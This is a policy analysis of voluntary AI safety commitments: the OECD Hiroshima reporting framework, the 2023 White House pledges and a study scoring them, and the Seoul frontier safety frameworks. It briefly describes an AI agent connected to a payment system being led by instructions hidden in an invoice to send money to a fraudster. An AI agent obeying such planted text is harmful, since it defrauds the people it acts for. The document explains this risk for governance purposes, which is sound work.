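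Bogen and colleagues would go further towards uniformity. They suggest minimum expectations for each report, more numbers, and follow-up questions on topics that tend to produce vague answers. For instance, a company could explain whether its safety team is independent of its product teams, who makes the decision in a high-risk case, and what its board oversees. They also propose a separate, lighter form for organisations with less capacity, to keep small companies taking part without lowering the standard for everyone.

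### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD tested version 2.0 with organisations from seven countries and launched it on 28 May 2026. According to the launch announcement reprinted in IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026), organisations that file reports "provide comparable information" on their AI practices. The OECD made four main changes:

- It distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each organisation can concentrate on the questions relevant to its role.
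- It simplified the form, mainly to help small and medium-sized companies.
- It linked the form to its online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, so that companies can name the tools they use.
- It updated the content to cover AI agents, systems that use tools such as a web browser or an email account to carry out tasks with limited human direction.

*Inside AI risk management*, a November 2026 blog post by OECD staff, says that several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and read how each one carries it out.

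The changes deal with some of the criticisms from the first year, but not all of them:

| Suggestion by Bogen and colleagues | Version 2.0 |
| --- | --- |
| Match questions to an organisation's role | Yes, with three roles |
| Mix structured and open questions | Yes, for several questions |
| Make reporting easier for small companies | A simpler form for everyone, and no separate light version |
| Let readers filter reports by role, size or topic | Readers can search by keyword, country and reporting period |
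| Ask for more numbers | Not among the changes the OECD announced |
| Separate planned measures from working ones | Not among the changes the OECD announced |
| Show which parts an independent auditor has reviewed | Not among the changes the OECD announced |

Splitting the questions by role is probably the most useful change. Under version 2.0, KDDI can answer as a deployer and OpenAI as a model developer. Readers would have less reason to compare the two directly, and could compare OpenAI with Anthropic on questions written for both. The roles will not suit every company, though. Microsoft, for example, develops models, builds applications and uses AI in its own operations. Some of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed in 2025 were already unsure which of their company's roles to write about.

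Tick-boxes make answers easier to count, but Alder and Birch could both tick a box for safety testing before release. Only the text box would show how their testing differed, and Birch could write very little there.

The revision also makes it harder to tell whether a company has improved, because its 2025 and 2026 reports are hard to compare where the OECD rewrote the questions. Bogen and colleagues had recommended a stable core of questions for this reason. The seven themes, however, remain the same.

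### Who filed in 2026

More than 50 organisations had pledged to use version 2.0 by its launch. The OECD published 31 reports on 2 October 2026, about 20 of them from organisations that had pledged. Well over half of the organisations that pledged still had no report by late November. They may still keep their pledge, because the OECD accepts reports at any time. It first asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis, but later announced that it would include those submitted by 15 January 2027.

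The group of filers changed a good deal:

- About 16 of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025 filed again, and about 15 of the 31 were new.
- Nine of the 31 were French, up from none in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch.
- Seven were Japanese, six American and four Canadian.
- Several do not develop AI models as their main business, such as RATP, which runs public transport in Paris.

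Participation did not fall when the OECD made the reports easier to compare. This is fairly weak evidence against the worry that comparison drives companies away, because the OECD did not publish scores, the new form was simpler, and a G7 host country was encouraging its own companies to join.

Among developers of the most capable models, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere all filed in 2026, and Google appears to have done so too. Anthropic filed although it was not on the public list of pledgers. Amazon and Mistral AI had pledged but had not filed by late November. Meta and xAI have not filed in either year.

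Meta, Mistral AI, Databricks, iGenius and Leonardo are the five companies that helped design the original questionnaire but have never answered it. Amazon, which also helped design it, filed in October 2025. SoftBank and Preferred Networks reported in 2025 and pledged to use version 2.0, but had not filed again by late November 2026. By then they had passed the 12-month point after which the OECD may remove an organisation from its list.

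### What the 2026 reports contain on AI agents

Version 2.0 includes direct questions about agents. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, a blog post from December 2026, gives a first analysis of the answers. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Their use ranges from a handful of internal research agents to features in thousands of product releases, in areas such as customer service, legal research and healthcare.

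| Organisations that build or deploy agents | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 26 | 100% |
| Report specific practices for identifying risks from agents | 20 | 77% |
| Describe how they cover agents in risk management throughout a system's life | 16 | 62% |
| Assess the whole system as well as the model | 8 | 31% |

Assessing the whole system means looking at the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, the other systems it connects to and the work it is doing. A model might be harmless when it only answers questions, but if a company connects it to a payment system, it could send money to a fraudster who hides instructions in an invoice. A test of the model alone might miss this danger, which comes from the connection.

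Like large firms that check the whole system, one company with fewer than ten employees told the OECD that it examines what each AI tool can connect to and what the tool could do without a person's involvement.

Producing a table like this from the 2025 reports would have taken a lot of guesswork. A buyer can see from it that most of the organisations do not describe an assessment of the whole system, and can ask its own supplier about this. The OECD can make this kind of comparison without ranking anyone, because the table counts practices across the group and does not score individual companies.

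The figures still depend on what companies chose to write, so they leave out organisations that assess the whole system but did not mention it, and include those that exaggerated their assessments. OECD staff also had to decide whether each written answer described a whole-system assessment, and another reader might have classified some answers differently. The sample is small and consists of volunteers, who are probably more careful than the average company that uses agents, so the share of all companies that check the whole system is likely to be below 31%.

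### Reporting on incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed security incidents involving their own agents in the summer of 2026. The original form had no questions about specific incidents like these. Its questions were about procedures: whether a company uses incident reports to identify risks, how it responds to incidents, whether it keeps records, and how it shares information with others. A company could answer all 39 questions truthfully and completely without mentioning an incident.

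Reports can also become outdated. Anthropic's 2026 report is for the second quarter, so the company probably filed it before its July disclosure. Because the OECD expects only annual updates, a company could file in June, have a serious incident in July and leave its report unchanged until the following summer. Customers would meanwhile be reading about safety practices that had failed.

Some companies that Ema and colleagues interviewed in 2025 were unsure whether a yearly update was the right frequency. Bogen and colleagues suggested in January 2026 that the OECD tie updates to major events, such as a serious incident or a large jump in what a system can do. The OECD could try this without new rules, because it can already ask an organisation for an additional submission between annual reports.

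## The 2023 White House commitments and how far companies kept them

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss the risks of AI. Two months later those four companies, along with Amazon, Meta and Inflection AI, agreed to eight voluntary commitments. The OECD asks companies to describe their practices every year, but the White House set up no regular process for checking whether companies kept their promises. Journalists and academics have done most of the checking.

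Officials consulted 20 other governments while developing the commitments. The White House named those governments in its September 2023 announcement but did not explain how much of the wording came from the companies.

### The eight commitments

The table summarises the July 2023 commitments, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The last column gives the number of yes-or-no indicators that Wang and colleagues later used to score each commitment.

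| Commitment | Main promises | Indicators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Red-teaming | Test models internally and with outside experts for risks such as help with weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying and bias | 3 |
| 2. Information sharing | Join or set up a forum on safety; share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | 4 |
| 3. Security of model weights | Limit access to staff who need it; run a programme to detect insider threats | 3 |
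| 4. Reports of flaws by outsiders | Offer bounties, contests or prizes | 2 |
| 5. AI-generated content | Watermark audio and images or record their origin; offer tools to check them | 4 |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish a report on every significant new model, including its limits and safety evaluations | 7 |
| 7. Research on social risks | Work on bias, privacy and the protection of children; empower trust and safety teams | 4 |
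| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as cancer and climate change; educate students, workers and citizens | 3 |

Some of these promises are specific enough to check, such as publishing reports with significant new models. Others are so general that it is hard to see how a company could break them, such as the promise to commit "generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children.

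The commitments also don't cover the decision to release a model. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that companies had promised nothing about open-sourcing models or about the principles they would use to decide whether to release one. Tim Fist, a researcher at a Washington think tank, argued in comments published by CNAS (2023) that there should probably be limits on how widely a developer can distribute a model that could threaten national security. Under the eight commitments, companies promised to test such models, but not to hold them back if the results are bad.

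There is no penalty for breaking any of the commitments. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the law firm DWT thought they would still provide "some measure of accountability" while the government developed binding rules. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a flatly false public promise could in principle lead to a case. But most of the commitments are worded so loosely that it would be hard to prove a company had broken them.

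### Three rounds of signing and a change of scope

Sixteen companies signed in three rounds:

- **July 2023 (seven companies):** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- **September 2023 (eight companies):** Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, as announced in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
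- **July 2024 (one company):** Apple, as announced in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

The companies that joined in September signed a different text. In July, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. In the September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), they applied to any model more powerful than the company's own most advanced one.

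If GPT-4 were the strongest model on the market and Cohere released a model that beat its own previous best but not GPT-4, the July scope would exclude the new model and the September scope would include it. For a company that already has the strongest model, the two scopes cover nearly the same models. The July scope would have covered few models from most of the September signers, because few of them were likely to overtake every rival.

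The new scope also had a gap. It compared a new model with the most advanced one the company had "produced", which, read literally, includes models the company never released. A company with a powerful internal model could therefore release a somewhat weaker one without triggering the commitments.

The September text was looser in other ways. Companies now had to pay attention to the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and they would red-team and share information in ways consistent with privacy law, regulations and their contracts. The contract qualifier matters most because companies write their own contracts. A developer could agree to keep a test result confidential and then cite that agreement as its reason for not sharing the result.

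It is unclear whether the new text also applied to the first seven companies. In April 2024, OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* still listed the commitments with their July 2023 scope.

### After the change of administration

The Biden administration intended the commitments to lead to law. In July 2023 it called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and in September it called them a bridge to government action. Biden's binding executive order on AI built on them. The Trump administration revoked that order in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that the commitments "were not undone".

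It is unclear what the 2023 commitments still require. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, but the text does not specify whose regulations count. The EU AI Act now covers some of those issues for developers that offer models in Europe. A company could therefore argue that some of its commitments have expired, and no official is responsible for deciding whether it is right.

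The text of the commitments is now on an archived White House website. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had removed its list of the Biden-era commitments from its website. Anthropic responded that it still stood by them. Outsiders could notice the change only because Anthropic had published the list. In September 2026, six companies signed a separate voluntary accord with the Trump administration.

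### What reporters found after a year

One year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Its main source, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses developers' safety work, gave the example of bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find flaws. OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, and the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He said even a bounty with many such exclusions "arguably complies with the commitment".

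Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments list this risk. Meta told Transformer that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a step towards self-copying. Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its testing of GPT-4o into one week. The White House text sets no minimum length for red-teaming, so one week may satisfy the commitment.

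MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signers how they had addressed each commitment, and all but Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues summarise these self-reported answers as showing evidence of work on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing, bug bounties and public reporting.

Supporters of the commitments point to their influence on later policy. Shannon Kellogg, a policy executive at Amazon, said they had served as a foundation for work with policymakers and with governments around the world. The G7 Code of Conduct, which followed three months after the first signing, repeats many of the commitments, but this influence is not evidence that companies kept them.

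### How the scoring study worked

Wang and colleagues carried out the first comprehensive assessment of all 16 companies. They proceeded as follows:

1. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase taken word for word from the White House text. Commitment 3, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for model weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights.
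2. They collected what each company had published up to 31 December 2024, including blog posts, technical reports, policies and descriptions of models. They used an AI search tool to find more documents, then read the results themselves. They did not count leaks, press reports or outside analysis.
3. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, giving 1 if they found enough public evidence and 0 if they did not. Each score came with a source and a quotation.
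4. All four researchers discussed the cases where the two scorers disagreed and settled on a final score.

Indicators that depended on a particular model were scored on the company's flagship model. A company's overall score is its share of the 30 points, so OpenAI's 25 points gave it 83.3%. Each indicator is worth one point, or about 3.3 percentage points, so public reporting, with seven indicators, counts more than three times as much as bug bounties, with two.

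The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, or 75.6%. Two people giving random yes-or-no answers, each saying yes 53% of the time, would agree on about half the pairs by chance (0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50). The scorers got about half of the way from chance to perfect agreement ((0.756 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51). Statisticians usually call that moderate agreement, so Wang and colleagues are a little generous in calling it substantial.

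The other 117 pairs average about seven per company, so small differences in the scores, such as the one-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, mean very little. The groups below differ by about ten points out of 30, which is much harder to attribute to the scorers' judgement.

### What the study found

| Company | Points out of 30 | Score | Signed | Frontier Model Forum member |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
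| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73.3% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 each | 66.7% | July 2023 | Yes |
| IBM | 16 | 53.3% | September 2023 | No |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 each | 50.0% | September 2023 | No |
| Cohere | 13 | 43.3% | September 2023 | No |
| Adobe | 11 (probably a misprint for 15) | 36.7% | September 2023 | No |
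| Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 each | 36.7% | September 2023 | No |
| Inflection AI | 11 | 36.7% | July 2023 | No |
| Apple | 4 | 13.3% | July 2024 | No |

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit industry association for developers of the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's six members had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

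Joining the forum explains only a little of this gap. Membership was the main reason seven companies got the point for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, but that is one of 30 indicators. The members are also among the largest developers, with staff who publish long documents about their models, and would probably have scored well without a forum.

Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. Six of those seven companies were also forum members, so it is hard to separate this explanation from the effect of forum membership. The seventh, Inflection, scored below the September average, which suggests that signing early made little difference. This is weak evidence because it comes from one company, which had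 lost its leaders and most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024.

Apple got 4 of 30 points. It had signed only five months before the cut-off date, while the other companies had at least 15 months.

Model weight security was the weakest area. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on this commitment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two out of three points, and no company got all three. Only Anthropic's published material mentioned a programme to deal with insider risk.

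Companies also scored poorly on bug bounties, averaging 34.4%, and eight got no points. This is surprising because outsiders have to know about a reward before they will look for flaws.

On information sharing, all 16 companies got a point for joining the US consortium, and nine got one for sharing safety information with other companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through their testing agreements.

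### Averages that do not match

The study's overall average differs between versions. It is 52% in an early version and 53% in a later one by Wang and colleagues. The published version gives 54% in its summary and 53.3% in its results, but the company scores it lists average about 52.5%.

A misprint in Adobe's score probably explains part of this. Wang and colleagues list Adobe at 36.7% but place it between companies with 50.0% and 43.4%. If Adobe's true score was 50.0%, the 16 scores average exactly 53.3%, and the averages for the September signers and for companies outside the Frontier Model Forum also match the published figures.

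The average score for the security of model weights appears as both 17% and 22.9%, but the lower figure fits the rest of the results. Each of the 16 companies could score up to three points. Eleven scored none, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored two each. Amazon and Google scored above zero but below those three, so they got one each. The total is 8 of 48 points, or 16.7%.

None of these differences affects the study's main conclusions. But anyone quoting a single average should make clear which version it comes from.

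### What the scores can and cannot show

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It does not show that a company broke its promise, because companies promised to publish what they did only in the commitment on public reporting. A company could have excellent protection against insiders and not disclose it, to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that each of the three indicators on weight security was met by at least one company, so others could probably disclose more without weakening their defences.

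A score of zero is stronger evidence of a broken promise on the 7 of 30 indicators that concern public reporting, because the companies had promised to publish. Even then, the commitments have to cover the model. Inflection signed the July text, which covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and it probably never released one, so its low score may partly reflect commitments that never applied to it.

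Some companies gained points because an indicator did not apply to them. The watermarking commitment covers audio and images, and eight of the 16 companies had no flagship model that produced either. All eight got full marks, which is the main reason this commitment had the highest average score, 92.2%. Other indicators lowered scores for the same reason, since some firms that scored zero on protecting model weights mostly don't develop models.

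Scale AI, which mainly sells data and testing services to other developers, scored 11 of 30 points, or 36.7%. It got four points for watermarking, which appears to have raised its percentage, and none for weight security, which appears to have lowered it. Without both sets of indicators, it would have 7 of 23 points, or 30.4%.

Earning a point doesn't show that a company kept its promise well, either. None of the five indicators OpenAI missed concerned bug bounties, even though Stein-Perlman had complained in July 2024 that its bug bounty programme excluded problems with its models. OpenAI may have changed the programme before December, or the researchers may have used a less strict standard than he did. OpenAI also got every point for red-teaming despite the reported one-week test of GPT-4o, because the study excluded press reports and did not score how long tests took.

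When a company's behaviour was contradictory, the researchers usually scored in the company's favour. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms makes child sexual exploitation harder to detect.

They were stricter with companies' own claims to have kept the commitments. Salesforce, for instance, cited its bug bounty programme but got no point because it had not said the programme covered its AI systems.

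The study can't show whether signing changed what companies did, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed. Its evidence also goes back to the beginning of 2023, six months before the first companies signed, so a company could get credit for things it was already doing, such as the bug bounty OpenAI launched in April 2023.

Every company received the point for reporting what its models can do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since a company that sells a model wants customers to know its strengths. The commitment probably made little difference. Companies scored much worse on promises that cost money and attract few customers, such as a programme to detect insider threats, which are a better test of whether the commitments had an effect.

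### Recommendations for later commitments

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations:

- **Be precise.** A commitment should state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it.
- **Fit the company.** Governments should tailor promises to individual companies or to a role in the AI supply chain, instead of asking a data supplier and a model developer for the same things.
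- **Allow public verification.** Companies could, for example, publish a report six months after signing that explains what they did about each commitment and whether they changed their behaviour.

Governments have already acted on some of this advice. In September 2024 the White House obtained commitments on sexual images made or shared without consent, with different duties for companies such as Meta and Microsoft depending on the platforms they run.

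Precise wording would have helped the researchers most, because vague wording was a main cause of their disagreements. But precise commitments might attract fewer signatures. A company willing to promise "robust" red-teaming may refuse to promise six weeks of it with an outside team, and a government that needs many signatures for an announcement has a reason to accept the vaguer text.

A report after six months would make companies disclose more, but it would not verify anything, because each company would write its own report, as companies do under the OECD's framework.

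### Evidence from other industries

Other industries have used voluntary programmes for longer, and researchers can often measure the results. The US chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes of practice on safety and pollution. In its early years, the programme did not require outside checks or set explicit penalties for members that fell short.

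King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. US law requires many factories to report how much of each toxic chemical they release, so King and Lenox could follow individual facilities of both members and non-members from 1987 to 1996. They found no evidence that members improved faster than other companies, and some evidence that members improved more slowly.

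The comparison group was essential. If members' pollution had fallen by 10% over those years while pollution at similar factories outside the programme fell by 12%, the programme would probably not have been the reason for the members' drop, though the association could have presented it as a success. Wang and colleagues had no comparison group and no measure of harm to compare with the promises.

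King and Lenox's explanation is close to what economists call free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without paying a fair share of its cost. After Bhopal, every chemical company gained if the public trusted the industry. A company could share that trust by joining the program, and save money by doing little. If enough members do this, the careful ones pay for a reputation that others use, so they have less reason to continue.

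AI developers face a similar temptation to join a forum, learn from the others and contribute nothing. Each one gains when competitors share news of a new jailbreak, but sharing its own takes staff time and may be embarrassing. Every company in the study had joined a forum, and seven got the point for one that shares information on risks.

The comparison is not exact, because 16 well-known AI companies, each watched by journalists and researchers, can escape notice less easily than hundreds of chemical plants. This should make free riding harder in AI, but only on things outsiders can see, such as published reports, and not on how a company protects its model weights, which outsiders cannot see.

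Programmes with outside audits have done better. ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing an organisation's effects on the environment. A factory has to adopt a policy, set targets and train staff, and an outside auditor decides whether to certify it. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. They found that certified facilities reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones, even after accounting for past emissions and legal compliance and trying to correct for cleaner facilities being more likely to join.

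That correction is difficult, because a factory already planning to clean up may also be more likely to seek certification. The auditors check a factory's management system, not whether its emissions are below a limit, and the factories they audit pay them. The result suggests that even fairly weak outside checks can help, but the certified facilities were already subject to binding pollution law. The US had no comparable law on AI when companies signed the White House commitments in 2023.

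An ISO 14001 auditor also has a detailed standard to audit against, whereas an auditor checking whether an AI developer had kept its promise to do robust red-teaming would first have to decide what "robust" means.

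## The Seoul summit commitments and companies that rewrote their own rules

When companies promised the White House in 2023 that they would test their models, nobody had written down how much testing would be enough. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments got companies to promise that each would write its own standard, publish it by a fixed date and follow it. In this document, called a frontier safety framework, a company names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and says what it will do if a model reaches them.

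Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework, and can later compare its behaviour with what it wrote. But the company can rewrite the framework if its standards become inconvenient.

### What the companies promised

Sixteen organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. The group was more international than the White House signatories, with members from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, France and China. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows that officials added names on 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit opened in Paris.

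The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has three "outcomes":

1. **Manage risks.** Companies assess their most advanced models before releasing them, set thresholds for severe risks, and explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds.
2. **Be accountable.** They assign staff and resources to this work and keep reviewing how they govern it.
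3. **Be transparent.** They tell the public how they are carrying out the first two, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They also explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, if they do at all.

The companies also reaffirmed eight practices, such as red-teaming and reporting what models can do, that closely match the eight White House commitments.

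In the strictest promise under the first outcome, a company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't keep the model's risks below its thresholds. Companies had to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. They could change their approach later if they explained the change publicly.

### Each company sets its own limits

A threshold in these commitments is the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it. Each company chooses its own thresholds and should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate. It should explain how it chose them and give examples of situations it would not accept. It should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. No government has to approve the thresholds, so two companies can set different ones for the same danger.

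On the last day in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU set out to develop shared risk thresholds themselves before the Paris summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

The Paris summit did not produce shared thresholds. Its closing statement only noted the voluntary commitments from earlier summits and dealt mostly with wider access to AI and AI's environmental effects. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, moved further from severe risks. Indian and foreign developers promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Neither promise concerns dangerous capabilities, and this summit did not produce shared thresholds either. The only limits that have come out of the Seoul promises are therefore the companies'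 own.

### Who published a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, which suggests the deadline made a difference.

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a public list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table combines two copies of the list, from early 2025 and December 2025.

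| Status | Signatories |
| --- | --- |
| Published by the Paris summit | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Published a draft by the summit and a final version later | xAI |
| Published after the summit | Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
| Had published nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

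Half of the 20 signatories met the deadline in full. The number of companies with frameworks then stopped growing. METR counted twelve in the March 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and twelve again in December. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, still counted twelve in March 2026. The commitments contain no penalty for missing the deadline.

Publishing a framework does not mean that a company has met the other promises. In December 2025 METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) recorded which elements each of the twelve contained. Three of them are close to what the companies had promised in Seoul:

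| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

Only six of the 20 signatories (Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had frameworks with all three elements. The count is slightly strict, because the Seoul text also lets companies base thresholds on things other than capabilities, such as estimates of risk. But it is lenient in another way, because METR recorded whether each element was present and did not grade it.

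*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks. A company that copied the best practices of all its peers would get only about half of the available marks, roughly three times the median. Many commitments were so vague that the assessors could not predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word.

### Two frameworks on biological weapons

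OpenAI and Anthropic both treat AI help with biological weapons as a severe risk, and METR quotes their thresholds side by side. The table compares OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 with version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
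| Lower threshold | "High": the model gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat | "CBRN-3": the model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such a weapon and use it |
| Response | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | A set of safeguards called ASL-3, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and protection against theft of the model |
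| Upper threshold | "Critical": the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole production process through lab equipment without a person | "CBRN-4": the model substantially helps a moderately resourced state weapons programme |
| Response | Safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model | Stronger safeguards, which Anthropic had largely left undefined |

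The lower thresholds are similar, but the upper ones differ. If a model connected to a robotic laboratory could make a known, dangerous virus with no human help, OpenAI would have to rate it "Critical". Under Anthropic's policy, the model would probably cross the lower threshold, since a novice could use it, but would not clearly cross the upper one.

OpenAI also measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, so a new model can count as "High" even if rival chatbots already give the same help. The Anthropic thresholds that METR quotes have no stated baseline.

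Neither company put a number on "meaningful" or "significantly", so even a reader with a model's full test results could not say for certain whether it had crossed a threshold, though the Seoul text asks for thresholds that make that judgment possible.

Both companies also made exceptions in case competitors were less careful, though the Seoul commitments do not mention competitors. OpenAI had said it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk. After its April 2025 rewrite, according to Fortune (2025), it would consider releasing even a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a threshold without equivalent protection.

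### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document where it usually publishes a model's safety information. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had not answered questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. Google published a short card about three weeks after the release and more detail on its safety tests later in April.

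On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that 60 British lawmakers had signed. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, from more than ten parties. They accused Google of a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitments and made three complaints:

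- Google was late in publishing safety information.
- The first model card was minimal and had no real detail on external evaluations.
- Google had refused to confirm whether bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute took part in testing.

They asked Google for a timeline for publishing safety reports on future models. One signatory, the former defence secretary Lord Browne, warned of "a dangerous race" if leading companies treated the commitments as optional.

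Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK institute and other outside testers, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". But the company told TIME that it gave the UK institute the model only after releasing it.

The wording of the Seoul commitments supports some of these complaints better than others. The complaint about lateness is understandable, but companies promised only "public transparency" and set no date, such as the day of release, for publishing safety information. They also said they would consider external evaluations "as appropriate", for example by their home government, which in Google's case is the United States. They did not promise the UK institute early access.

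The last complaint is the strongest. The companies promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. Google did not explain this for Gemini 2.5 Pro when journalists asked in April, though it could have kept the promise with one sentence in the model card.

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the UK institute this access. When the magazine asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, officials replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

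The Seoul text does not name a body to hear complaints like the lawmakers' or to decide whether a company has broken a promise. Google could therefore say that it had complied, its critics could disagree, and the dispute ended without a ruling.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, in September 2023. It committed to adopt stricter safeguards if a model gained a certain dangerous capability, and to pause training or delay the model's release if it could not do so in time. On 24 February 2026, a few days after the New Delhi summit, Anthropic published version 3.0, which dropped the pause commitment.

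Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- **Tests were ambiguous.** Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue easily that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not prove that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and by the time such a trial ends, developers have more powerful models.
- **Governments had not acted.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to require safeguards too. But US politics had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth.
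- **One company could not meet the highest standards alone.** Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible".

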